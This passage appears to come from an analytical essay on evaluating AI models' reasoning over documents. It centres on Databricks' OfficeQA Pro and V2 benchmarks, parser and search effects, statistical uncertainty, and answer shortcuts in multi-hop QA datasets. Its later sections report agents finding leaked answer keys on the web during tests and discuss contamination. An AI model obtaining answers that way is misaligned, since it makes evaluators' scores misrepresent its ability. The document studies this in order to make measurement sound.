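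The argument depends on the second step, reasoning, which researchers can test by giving a model the right pages and counting the wrong answers that remain. Databricks, a data and AI software company, did this in March 2026 with *OfficeQA Pro*, a set of 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin. The Treasury has published the Bulletin since 1939, monthly until 1982 and quarterly afterwards. The collection has 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers, and issues from before 1996 are scans of printed pages.

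### How Databricks chose the questions

Databricks staff wrote the first questions, and annotators from two data-labelling firms wrote the rest while looking through the bulletins. USAFacts, a non-profit that analyses government data, checked that a real analyst might ask them. One question requires fitting a straight line to federal income tax receipts for 1929 to 1942. Another requires adding up monthly defence spending for 1940 and for 1953, correcting for inflation, and finding the difference. About 62% of the questions require more than basic arithmetic, 22% require a figure from the web, such as an old exchange rate, and 3% require reading a chart.

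A second annotator answered each question using the same pages as its writer, and a third reviewed any disagreement. Reviewers then checked the questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers twice. They reworded a question if an agent's answer was as defensible as the answer key's, and corrected the key if the agent was right and the key was wrong. This check only catches errors that an agent's answer exposes, so it would miss a wrong answer in the key that the agents happened to reproduce.

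Databricks also removed the questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, which left 246. It then tested an agent built on each model on these questions. Both agents solved 113 of them, which became the "easy" part of the full set, and the other 133 became OfficeQA Pro.

At least one of two good agents therefore got every OfficeQA Pro question wrong, so a model that scores 48% doesn't necessarily fail half of ordinary questions about Treasury documents. If it also solved all the easy questions, it would score 72% on the full set, and even the full set excludes questions that models can answer from memory. Some questions count as hard only by chance, since an agent that solves a question four times out of five will sometimes fail it when tested. The filter used only a Claude and a GPT model, so it removed questions that suited those two families but not questions that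 suited Google's Gemini, which biases comparisons slightly in Gemini's favour.

### From memory to the exact pages

Databricks tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all of which now have stronger successors. In some settings the model wrote a single reply, and in others it worked as an agent that could search files, run programs and look things up on the web. "Full corpus" means the agent had to find the evidence in all 89,000 pages. "Oracle pages" are the exact pages that hold the needed figures. The model received either the original PDFs or parsed text, meaning text and tables that Databricks' own commercial parser had already extracted from the PDFs. Scores are in percent.

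| Setting | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply, closed book | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Single reply, web search | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Agent, full corpus, PDFs | 48.1 | 36.1 | 18.0 |
| Agent, full corpus, parsed text | 54.1 | 56.4 | 29.3 |
| Agent, oracle pages, PDFs | 60.9 | 54.9 | 39.1 |
| Agent, oracle pages, parsed text | 66.9 | 65.4 | 46.6 |
| Single reply, oracle pages and web search, PDFs | 36.1 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
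| Single reply, oracle pages and web search, parsed text | 57.1 | 65.4 | 56.4 |

The closed-book scores are low partly because Databricks had removed the questions that earlier models could answer from memory. With web search, Opus 4.6 scored only 3%, mostly because it reached its output limit while still searching and so gave no final answer to about 80% of the questions.

Models do not always score higher when given the exact pages than when they have to find them. Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% in a single reply with the exact PDF pages and 48.1% as an agent that had to find those pages itself. Gemini did better with the pages supplied, scoring 52.6% in a single reply and 39.1% as an agent. In the single-reply setting, the model looked at an image of the page. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, the agents never did this and relied on text-recognition programs instead.

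A score with oracle pages therefore depends on more than reasoning. *Introducing OfficeQA*, the Databricks post that launched the first version of the benchmark, called this setting an upper bound on performance. In the later test, however, Opus 4.6 scored 12 points higher with better tools and no help finding the pages than it did with oracle pages.

### Working the subtraction

If only the agent settings are compared, the score with oracle pages minus the score on the full corpus should give the cost of searching. Parsed text minus PDFs should likewise give the cost of reading the documents. The differences, in percentage points, are:

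| Help given | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle pages, when working from PDFs | 12.8 | 18.8 | 21.1 |
| Oracle pages, when working from parsed text | 12.8 | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| Parsed text, on the full corpus | 6.0 | 20.3 | 11.3 |
| Parsed text, with oracle pages | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Both together | 18.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 |

Giving Opus 4.6 the oracle pages adds 12.8 points in either format, and using parsed text adds 6.0 points with or without those pages.

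For GPT-5.4, the split between search and parsing depends on the order in which they are subtracted. Supplying the pages first attributes 18.8 points to search and 10.5 to parsing. Supplying parsed text first attributes 20.3 points to parsing and 9.0 to search. The total is 29.3 points either way, and nothing in the data favours either order.

The two kinds of help overlap. GPT-5.4 answered 25 more questions correctly with oracle pages alone, 27 more with parsed text alone, and 39 more with both, so either kind of help would have been enough for about 25 + 27 − 39 = 13 questions. (These are net figures, since help can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.) The overlap fits how the agent worked. It ran a text-recognition program over the scans page by page, and a search for a word fails if the program has garbled it, so clean text helps the agent find a page as well as read it. Averaging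 over the two orders in which the help can be added gives 13.9 points for search and 15.4 for parsing, but this divides the 13 questions by convention and doesn't show what caused each failure.

The results of this test are evidence against the second step of the objection. Opus 4.6 got 69 of the 133 questions wrong when given PDFs and the full corpus, and still got 44 wrong when given the exact pages in parsed form. Better access to the figures thus removed 36% of its errors, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Gemini, so most errors remained for all three models.

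Parsed oracle pages don't guarantee the right figures, so this doesn't settle the matter. For example, one parsed table in *OfficeQA Pro* has misread values for July 1941 and May 1942. The paper estimates the failure rate due to parsing errors at 40–50% for agents that worked from PDFs. Even if that is a share of failures and not of questions, it would be 21 to 26 points for Opus 4.6, but parsed text raised its score by only 6. Either many of the same errors survive in the parsed text, or the estimate is too high.

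### How much depends on the parser

The clearest evidence that document reading affects scores is a Databricks test that changed only the parser and kept the agent, search tools and questions the same. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source parser Docling, and 31.1% with the commercial parser unstructured.io. Scores varied by 19 points even though the models' reasoning ability was the same each time.

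Databricks sells the winning parser, which is a reason for caution, but the choice of questions probably worked against its product. The two agents used to sort easy questions from hard ones read text from Databricks' parser, so the questions on which it helped most were likely to end up in the easy set. The abstract also understates the gain. Its average relative gain of 16.1% matches the runs with oracle pages, while on the full corpus the three agents' average rose from 34.1% to 46.6%, a relative gain of 37%.

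The age of the documents also matters. When GPT-5.4 received the exact PDF pages in the single-reply setting, it did about 15% worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on questions about later documents. The gap was about 5% for the other two models. Nothing suggests that the older documents require harder arithmetic, so the gap probably comes mainly from scan quality.

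Parsing also takes up an agent's time. Opus 4.6 averaged 31 minutes per question when working from the full set of PDFs and just over 5 minutes when given parsed text.

### Errors that remain with the right pages

*OfficeQA Pro* reports that when agents were given parsed oracle pages, most of their remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula. The rest included values taken from the wrong row or column, wrong historical statistics from the web, and failures on questions about charts, which the parsed text left out. The paper gives no counts, so readers have to judge which kinds of error are failures of reasoning.

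Early rounding looks trivial, but the question about income tax receipts shows how much damage it can do. The answer consists of the slope and the intercept of the fitted line, in billions of dollars, each rounded to three decimal places. The intercept is

intercept = mean receipts − slope × mean year,

and the mean of the years 1929 to 1942 is 1935.5. If a model rounds the slope to three decimals before using it here, the slope can be off by 0.0005, and the intercept by 0.0005 × 1935.5, or almost 1 billion dollars. The required precision is a thousandth of a billion. A model that does this has found the right table, read fourteen values correctly and chosen the right method, and it still scores zero. In the terms that Sinha and colleagues use, that is a failure of execution, and the plan was fine.

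Wrong formulas are a more mixed category of error. The paper's example is using the sample variance where the question calls for the population variance. The sample variance divides by n − 1 instead of n, so for twelve monthly figures it is about 9% larger. If the question makes clear which variance is appropriate, choosing correctly takes some statistical understanding. If it doesn't, the model has to guess which convention the question's author intended, and a wrong guess is more like a wrong answer format than bad reasoning.

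A model may take a value from the wrong row because it misread the table, for example by mistaking Belmar's figure for Corlan's. It may also have misunderstood a definition, such as by confusing total public debt with the part that bears interest, which most people would call a reasoning error. A wrong figure from the web is a retrieval failure that oracle pages can't prevent, because they cover only the bulletins. If a chart is missing from the parsed text, the resulting error isn't the model's fault.

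If rounding and formulas account for more than half of Opus 4.6's 44 remaining errors, then the model got at least 23 questions, or 17% of the benchmark, wrong for those reasons. The objection therefore goes too far. A low score on OfficeQA Pro does reflect on the model, but it seems to reflect its care in carrying out a calculation more than its ability to plan one.

### Whether finding the right figure takes reasoning

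Finding the right figure in official statistics can take reasoning, although the objection also treats it as a clerical job that comes beforehand. One OfficeQA question asks for the sum of the public debt that US government accounts held at the end of each fiscal year from 2005 to 2009. Databricks describes an agent that took the figures from the June 2010 bulletin instead of the September issue, which had revised them, so its total was off by 21 million dollars, or 0.01%. In another case, an agent used fiscal years instead of calendar years for 8 of the values in a 25-year series, and its final answer was 31.6% off.

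The agents often stopped at the first plausible number, even though they were instructed to use the latest revision and not to rely on the first match. Attempts to make them check for revisions led them to search repeatedly, which filled their context (the text a model can take into account at once) until they lost track of results they had already confirmed. Planning includes deciding whether a figure is final and when to stop looking.

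With oracle pages, the model doesn't have to make these decisions. An agent that receives only the September 2010 page can't choose the June figures by mistake. The 12.8 points that Opus 4.6 gained from oracle pages therefore came partly from skipping these judgements as well as the search, and attributing the whole gain to retrieval understates how much reasoning the full task requires.

But much of the retrieval loss comes from the search tool rather than the model's judgement. Databricks compared ways of searching the parsed text, including vector search, in which a program cuts the documents into chunks and finds those closest in meaning to the query. The chunks were 1,024 tokens long, and many contained the middle of a table without its headings. GPT-5.4 scored 39.1% with this tool, and 49.6% when Databricks added the bulletin's date, the page header and the table's name to each chunk.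 Gemini's score rose from 26.3% to 33.8% with these labels, and to 45.1% when it could also search the files for exact words. Opus 4.6 gained less from the labels, going from 45.9% to 49.6%. The labels helped because they showed the models what the numbers were, not because the models got better at telling two debt series apart.

A modified oracle test could separate searching for pages from choosing among them. Researchers could give a model the right page along with several similar but wrong ones, such as the June 2010 page next to the September one, or the same table for calendar and fiscal years. The model would not have to search, but it would still have to choose the right page. Comparing its score with the ordinary oracle score would show how much having to choose lowers performance.

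### When the answer key may be out of date

If finding the latest revision of a figure is part of the task, the answer key has to contain that revision. Bozhinov says in *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* that the benchmark's key sometimes doesn't. He writes for Parsewise, whose document-search system answered 78 of the 133 questions correctly (58.65%). He says the system also found better answers than the key's for 15 other questions, because later bulletins had revised the data, in some cases more than ten years afterwards. Counting those 15 as correct raises the score to 69.92%. Databricks had not yet confirmed the revisions when he wrote.

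The claim is plausible, since annotators who build a question from one bulletin have little reason to look through the next ten years of issues. If all 15 are right, a system that follows the instructions perfectly loses 11 points for doing so. But the higher score can't be compared with other systems' scores. Parsewise looked for errors in the key where its own answers had been marked wrong, and other systems may have given some of the same answers. A fair comparison would rescore every system against the corrected key.

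### Three people and thirty questions

Databricks also had three people answer 30 questions drawn at random from the full set, including easy ones. These people had helped write the benchmark but didn't answer questions they had written themselves. They first searched the full collection through a public website and later received the exact pages. The agent figures below are averages over the three models.

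| Setting | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| People, full corpus | 34.6% | 31.4 |
| Agents, full corpus, PDFs | 50.0% | 15.4 |
| Agents, full corpus, parsed text | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| People, oracle pages | 51.1% | 19.2 |
| Agents, oracle pages, PDFs | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Agents, oracle pages, parsed text | 72.2% | 2.1 |

With only 30 questions, one person's score has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the exact gaps mean little and the kinds of mistakes are more informative. Even when they had the right page, people most often failed by picking a figure defined slightly differently from the one in the question. They also mixed up units, gave percentages instead of decimals and mistyped numbers, which the agents never did.

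People's scores fell 16.5 points when they had to find the pages themselves, even though people can read a blurry scan without a parser. The agents' scores fell 21.1 points with PDFs and 15.5 with parsed text. When parsing isn't a problem, having to search this archive seems to lower scores by about the same amount for people and agents.

Even trained annotators given the exact pages matched the answer key only half the time. Databricks says that a numerate college graduate should be able to solve the questions. That is probably true of the mathematics, but the benchmark also requires doing fourteen readings and a regression without a mistake.

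### What a tolerance for small errors lets in

The main score allows no deviation. If the answer is 543 million, 543.1 million is wrong. Databricks also reports scores that accept errors of up to 0.1%, 1% or 5%, which help distinguish some kinds of failure. The outdated debt figures, 0.01% off, would pass at the 0.1% level, while the confusion of fiscal and calendar years would fail at all three. A misread digit can cause a large or small error. Reading 508 as 608 is a 20% error in a single value, but only a 1.6% error in the sum of twelve monthly values of about that size.

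Accepting approximate answers also gives models credit for rough knowledge. In the closed-book setting, where the three models saw none of the documents, they scored under 3% when the answer had to be exact and between 17% and 24% when it could be off by 5%. Neither score isolates reasoning, because a model can fail the strict one by rounding a step too soon and pass the lenient one with a good guess.

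### How much is chance

A benchmark of 133 questions is a small sample of the questions one could ask about the Treasury Bulletin. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Opus 4.6 scored 48.1% on 133 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of 8.5 percentage points. Its true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 57%.

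Comparisons on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions whose result changes matter. With parsed text, Opus 4.6 had a net gain of 8 questions on the full corpus. If parsing fixed 8 answers and broke none, a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it fixed 16 and broke 8, the probability would be about 15%. The published totals are the same in both cases, so readers would need question-by-question results to judge how easily chance could explain the 6-point gain.

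The comparison of table formats shows how easy it is to read too much into such differences. Seven of the eleven models did slightly better with HTML than with Markdown, but the average was 43.1% for HTML and 43.5% for Markdown. Opus 4.5 did 9 points better with Markdown, while its successor, Opus 4.6, did 1.5 points better with HTML. The two models may really differ in this respect, but chance seems more likely to explain most of the difference.

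Agents' answers also vary from one run to the next. Databricks ran three agents four times each and took the most common answer to each question. This gave modest gains, mostly for the weaker agents, which suggests that more of their errors were random. The stronger agents tended to give the same answers each time, including the wrong ones.

### OfficeQA Pro V2

Seven months after launching OfficeQA, Databricks released a second benchmark to test whether progress on the first carries over to unfamiliar documents. *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes 90 questions about the federal government's accounts of receipts and expenditures, which run to about 120,000 pages and cover 1793 to 2024. This time, software picked a period, topic, method of analysis and number of sources for each question, and an agent then searched the documents and wrote a question to match. Other agents tried to solve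 each question from scratch, and people reviewed the questions that passed.

One easy question is what John Jay, the first Chief Justice, earned in the second half of 1793. The relevant page lists four payments to him, some marked only "do.", an old abbreviation for "ditto", and two of the four payments fall in the right months. Adding those two is trivial, so the question mostly tests whether a system can find and read an eighteenth-century page.

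A medium one asks for the average yearly increase in Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994, using a straight-line fit. The model has to collect five figures, each from a different annual report and each in its latest revised form. But with five evenly spaced years, the slope of the line is

slope = (2(y₁₉₉₄ − y₁₉₉₀) + (y₁₉₉₃ − y₁₉₉₁)) / 10,

where y is the spending in each year, and the figure for 1992 drops out. A model that took the 1992 value from the wrong column, or made it up, would still get full marks. The first step of the objection, that a right answer needs the right figures, therefore has exceptions even on a benchmark built to enforce it.

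### What the V2 averages cover

Databricks tested models in two kinds of agent software. One was the model supplier's own, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The other was Genie, Databricks' commercial agent. The post contains several averages that cover different groups:

| Group | Supplier's software | Genie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 points |
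| Five models run in both | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 points |

The 50.0% is the sum of the two figures that the post gives for the five models. The post also reports a 24.0-point gain for Genie right after giving the four-model average of 37.5%. Adding the two gives 61.5%, which is higher than Genie's best single result of 60%, so the gain must come from the five-model group. That group evidently includes weaker models, such as Sonnet 5, which scored only 15.6% in Claude Code.

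The two groups are 11.5 points apart in the suppliers' software and less than 3 points apart in Genie, so the surrounding software can hide or exaggerate differences between models. Comparing models on V2 in the suppliers' software partly measures how well Claude Code and Codex handle old PDFs.

Much of Genie's advantage may come from its parser rather than its agent software, to which the post attributes the gains. Genie works from parsed text, while the suppliers' agents had to read the PDFs themselves. On OfficeQA Pro, parsed text alone raised the average of three agents by 12.5 points, not far from Genie's 15.3 on the four V2 models. Fable 5's results support this reading. In Claude Code, it kept trying to parse large numbers of documents, at an average cost of $37 per question. In Genie, it scored 14 points higher at about a ninth of the cost. Databricks has published the parsed documents,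 so anyone can run Claude Code and Codex on them to measure how much of the advantage comes from the agent software.

Databricks first used V2 in a competition between 11 academic teams, whose agents averaged 41.1%. The winning team scored 63.3%, answering three more questions correctly than the best Genie result. On a 90-question test, scores near 50% have a margin of error of about 10 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

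### Counting the sources

The V2 post also says that the new questions draw on 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two for OfficeQA Pro. It reports that 74.4% of V2 questions need four or more sources, compared with 62.4% for OfficeQA Pro.

The 62.4% figure can't refer to bulletins. If 62.4% of the questions needed at least four bulletins and the rest at least one, the average would be at least 2.9. *OfficeQA Pro* itself reports that only 11% of its questions need three or more bulletins. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the source bulletins for 100 questions from the full set. Of the first 18 hard questions on its list, 14 come from a single bulletin, three from two and one from four.

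The 62.4% may be based on a count of pages, since the original paper sorts questions by whether they need more than three distinct pages, or it may be a mix-up with the 62% of questions that need more than basic arithmetic. Either way, comparing 62% with 74% greatly understates the difference between the two benchmarks. An agent can answer most OfficeQA Pro questions once it has found the right issue of the Bulletin, but on V2 it usually has to find several reports and make their figures comparable.

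### Newer scores on OfficeQA Pro

Newer models have done somewhat better on the original 133 questions. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, that model scored 57.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.1% in a Databricks evaluation that used images of the pages. Bozhinov reports 52.6% for GPT-5.5. His own company claims to have passed Fable 5 on the published key, with 78 correct answers against 77. Opus 4.8 has the same score as Opus 4.6 had in March, which may reflect a different set-up, chance or a lack of progress on this task.

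*OfficeQA* scores from other sources can come from a different test with the same name. The version in EvalScope, a public toolkit for testing models, gives the agent parsed text and simple search commands instead of PDFs. When Databricks tested three agents on the full corpus in March, parsed text raised their scores by 6 to 20 points, so EvalScope scores aren't directly comparable with Fable 5's 57.9%.

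## Correct answers reached without the intended steps

Many wrong answers on OfficeQA Pro have little to do with reasoning, and the same can be true of right answers. A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer while skipping steps the question's author intended. In the invented region of Arvia, Belmar and Corlan, a model might correctly answer "Arvia" because a single clue identifies the country, because it guessed with a one-in-three chance of being right, because it had memorized the figures, or because it found the answer key on the web. A scoring program checks only the answer, so researchers have to change the test to find out how the model reached it.

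### One clue instead of two

The best-known evidence concerns HotpotQA, in which a model gets ten Wikipedia paragraphs and should need two of them to answer a question. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine them, and took its answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

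One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that their former name was "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

People can take the same shortcut. Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs from a group of graduate students, who still reached an F1 of 82.1 on 200 questions of this type. Students who saw all ten paragraphs reached 87.4. When the researchers went through 100 questions by hand, they found only 27 that required both steps. In 35 others, the remaining paragraphs contained no rival answer of the right kind. In 26, part of the question was superfluous, and 8 had only one step to begin with. (The last 4 had wrong or ambiguous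 answers.)

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model to one sentence at a time and asked it to pick a sentence that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random choice. Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so this somewhat overstates how many questions such a model could answer. Words shared with the question can identify the right sentence. For example, one question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and the sentence that names Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office".

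These models are long obsolete, but the results describe the questions, which haven't changed.

Min and colleagues also tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones their model was especially likely to mistake for relevant. Its F1 fell to 46.8, but rose again to 60.1 after they trained it on such paragraphs. The model still scored 53.1 when given the two needed paragraphs and 500 irrelevant ones, so adding more text to search weakens the shortcut but does not remove it.

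### Building chains that need every link

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent the problem while writing the questions. They joined single-step questions into chains and tested each link before keeping it. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To test the link, they removed the name from the second question and gave it to a model together with the right paragraph and nine others. If the model could still answer, the second step didn't depend on the first, and they dropped the pair. They also dropped it if a model could answer the first question without any paragraphs. With M for the model's answer, C for the paragraphs, and q and a for each question and its answer, a pair had to satisfy

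M(q₂ with a₁ removed; C) ≠ a₂ and M(q₁; no paragraphs) ≠ a₁.

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

Trivedi and colleagues explain the need for this with a variant of the formula for long chains. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes a chain of k steps with probability at most p^k. It may also be able to answer the last step without the earlier ones, with a probability r that doesn't shrink as the chain grows. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, this shortcut becomes more likely to succeed than the full chain at seven steps, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Adding hops to a benchmark whose steps are loosely linked can therefore make its scores depend more on shortcuts.

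The finished benchmark has 24,814 questions with two to four steps. A model that could read only one paragraph scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. The best multi-hop model reached 49.8 F1, compared with 78.0 for people. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark whose makers combined facts using a small set of handwritten rules, the model score was 79.8 and the human score was 83.2.

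Even after this repair, 21% of the second questions in the finished validation set failed the test when Trivedi and colleagues repeated it with newly trained models. They therefore added a stricter version that pairs every question with an identically worded twin whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A model gets credit for a pair only if it recognizes that one twin has an answer and the other doesn't. A model that skips to the last step tends to answer both.

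Of MuSiQue's checks, the one for answers from memory is the most outdated, because it relied on the language models of 2021. A current model can almost certainly name Sam Nujoma's successor from memory, so a high score today may partly reflect knowledge of Wikipedia. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on 2,417 of its questions with the paragraphs supplied. That paper also excluded 22 training questions that matched a test question or one of its steps, although Trivedi and colleagues had designed the split to avoid such overlaps.

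### The same shortcut in a table

Suppose the table for the invented region also lists teachers.

| Country | Secondary pupils | Secondary teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 600,000 | 38,000 |
| Belmar | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| Corlan | 100,000 | 8,000 |

A model can answer "How many secondary teachers work in the country with the most secondary pupils?" without comparing pupil numbers. The table has three teacher figures, and the intended first step identifies which one to report. But taking the largest number in the teachers column also gives the correct answer, 38,000. Large countries tend to have more of everything, so the country with the highest value in one column often has the highest in others. Text has no close equivalent of this shortcut. Deleting the first step from the question wouldn't necessarily reveal the shortcut, since a model might take the maximum only when the question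 mentions "the most".

A benchmark maker can avoid this by choosing conditions unrelated to size. If the condition is the fewest pupils per teacher, the country is Belmar, with 12, and the answer is 25,000, which is neither the largest nor the smallest figure in its column. A program that generates questions could try a few simple rules on each one (take the maximum, take the first row, take the latest year) and discard any question that a rule answers correctly.

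Tables can also contain superfluous clues. If the statistical office publishes a column with each country's share of the region's pupils, the question about Arvia's 60% needs one row and no arithmetic. A sensible analyst would use that column too, but the model's answer is then no longer evidence that it can calculate a share. HybridQA's table-only and passage-only baselines test for a related fault, whether one source is enough to answer a question, but they don't show whether a single cell is enough.

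The lack of rival answers is probably less of a problem in a large statistical catalogue. A model searching the tables of Statistics Netherlands finds many figures of the right type, from tables that differ only in the year or definition. The shortcut is also harder to use for sums and averages, because every value affects the result. It was also harder to use for HotpotQA questions that compare two named things, but those questions have a different weakness.

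### Few possible answers

Answering "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" requires two birth dates, which are usually in separate paragraphs. The single-paragraph model of Min and colleagues scored 54.5 on such questions. This is close to chance, as they note, because there are only two possible answers.

The table gives the chance that a blind guess is correct for several questions about the three countries, assuming all possible answers are equally likely.

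| Question | Possible answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Does Arvia have more pupils than Belmar? | 2 | 50% |
| Which country has the most pupils? | 3 | 33% |
| Where does Belmar rank? | 3 | 33% |
| What is the order of all three? | 6 | 17% |
| Which countries have more than 200,000 pupils, if at least one does? | 7 | 14% |
| Which country has the most, and what is its share in whole percent? | 204 | 0.5% |

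In the last row, the largest of three shares must be between 33% and 100%, so each of the three countries has 68 possible whole percentages. Asking for the share as well as the country makes a lucky guess about 70 times less likely. If the scoring program accepts errors of up to 5%, the seven whole percentages from 57% to 63% count as correct, and the chance of a lucky guess rises to 3.4%.

Partial credit helps a guesser even more. On the question about countries with more than 200,000 pupils, a model that always lists all three countries would get an average F1 of 0.70 over the seven possible answers, compared with 14% by exact match.

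If a model knows a share a of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is s = a + (1 − a)g. Solving for a gives

a = (s − g) / (1 − g).

A score of 70% on questions with three possible answers therefore corresponds to answering 55% of them correctly without guessing. The score of 54.5 on birth dates corresponds to about 9%.

But blind chance can be much too low a baseline, because models rarely guess blindly. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, so a blind guesser would score 10%. A model they trained on the questions and options, without the paragraphs, scored 68%. With the paragraphs, their best model trained on the multiple-choice version scored 70%. With 0.68 as the guessing rate, the formula suggests that reading the paragraphs supplied the answer to only about 6% of the questions. The wrong options were names picked at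 random from the paragraphs, so a question about an employer might have only one organization among its options. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that better options would make the test harder. But the model without documents still scored 60% on WikiHop, an older benchmark that came with its own options.

Answers about real countries are also easy to guess. Someone who always names the most populous country in a region will be right about most questions that ask which country has the most pupils, teachers or hospital beds. The proper baseline is the same model's score on the same questions without the table. A benchmark that averages yes-or-no questions, rankings and calculated values into a single score needs this baseline for each type, because a change in the mix of questions would change the score even if the models stayed the same.

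### Figures the model already knows

A model that answers without the table may be guessing well, or it may have been trained on the table. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) includes a test that distinguishes these possibilities for whole datasets. The prompt instructs the model to act as an autocomplete program for tables and shows how another dataset continues, here one on Californian house prices. It then gives the first rows of the dataset under test and stops mid-row.

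In one example, the dataset is a widely copied extract of US census records, with a row for each person. The prompt stopped in the third row, partway through the job title "Handlers-cleaners". The model finished the word and the row, then continued with the next two people in the real file, a 53-year-old with the statistical weight 234721 and a 28-year-old with the weight 338409. A model has almost no chance of guessing a six-digit weight, though it might well guess that a person works 40 hours a week.

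Passing this test is strong evidence that a model has memorized at least the beginning of the file. It may have memorized little else, since the first rows of a popular dataset also appear in many tutorials. Failing the test is weaker evidence against memorization, because a model that can't reproduce a table of enrolment figures may still have learned the only one it needs, Arvia's, from a news article.

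A more informative test for official statistics would be to hide single cells in the middle of a table and ask the model to fill them in. The answers would have to match to the last digit, because a country's population in 2013 is easy to estimate from the 2012 and 2014 figures. The World Bank's country data are an obvious candidate for such a test because the web holds many copies of them.

Revised statistics offer another way to detect when a model is answering from memory. If a model receives a table with Arvia's revised figure of 612,000, which makes the share 60.5%, and still answers 60.0%, it has probably used the old figure, which isn't in the table. Rounding to a whole percentage makes this check useless too, because both figures then give 60%.

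A filter that removes questions models can answer from memory, like the one Databricks used for OfficeQA Pro, may miss questions where a model remembers only part of the chain, such as which country is the largest, and works out the rest properly. With 97% accuracy per step, reliably remembering four of the nine steps in the Arvia question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 76% to 0.97^5, or 86%, with no improvement in reasoning. The general form of Trivedi and colleagues' condition would address this by requiring that a model without documents fail every step of the chain, though in practice they checked only the first step of each pair. A benchmark that stores its intermediate values could check every step with one short question per value.

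### Answer keys on the web

An agent with web access can find the answer key during the test, even if it never saw the key in training. Scale Labs' *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, hosted some of the leaked questions and answers. When the researchers blocked the site, the agents' accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

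The agents still got many of those questions right afterwards. They may have been able to solve them without the key, or they may have found the answers elsewhere. Scale Labs' further experiments suggest that Hugging Face wasn't the only source. Either way, counting the questions for which an agent opened a page with the answer doesn't measure how many points it gained unfairly.

OfficeQA is exposed to the same risk. Databricks first kept the questions and answers in a public GitHub repository. By May 2026 it had moved them to Hugging Face, where people must request access to download them, and it said the reason was agents browsing the web. Cutting agents off from the web would be safer, but some OfficeQA Pro questions need figures from outside the bulletins. An evaluator could save those figures in advance and supply them as files, though the model would no longer have to find them.

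Restricting access also doesn't remove earlier copies. Databricks had released the data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone republish them, and a model whose developers collected web pages before the restriction may have the answers in its training data.

Leaks can also be partial. In November 2026, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* printed the identification numbers of 100 OfficeQA questions beside the Treasury Bulletin issues that hold the answers. The list contains no answers or question texts, so it doesn't help an agent that sees only the question. But if an evaluator's files include the identification number, an agent that finds the list can skip most of the search. The 89,000 pages come from roughly 700 issues, so knowing the issue leaves about 130 pages to search.

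It is hard to tell from published scores whether any of this has happened. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives OfficeQA Pro scores for several competitors. The table compares them with the scores that Agentpedia and Bozhinov reported for the same models.

| Model | Moonshot's test | Other report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9 | 57.9 |
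| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 52.6 |

Kimi K3 scored 63.3. Moonshot's scores are 8 to 16 points higher, although Moonshot supplied the documents only as page images in its test. The lower scores for the two Claude models also come from a test with page images.

An agent that found the answers online would produce a gap like this, but so would more generous scoring, a setting that lets the model work longer, or better image-reading tools. According to the card, Moonshot ran most models at maximum effort, which may explain some of the gap. Moonshot doesn't say there whether the agents could search the web or how it treated answers they looked up. Access to the official files was already restricted when these tests were run in the summer of 2026, so a leak is not the most likely explanation.

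Logs would show whether an agent looked up an answer or worked it out. Scale Labs published the complete records of its runs so that others could check which pages the agents had opened, and anyone reporting an OfficeQA score could do the same. An evaluator could also decide beforehand to count looked-up answers as wrong. That rule is simple but a little harsh, because an agent may come across the answer key after it has already worked out the answer.

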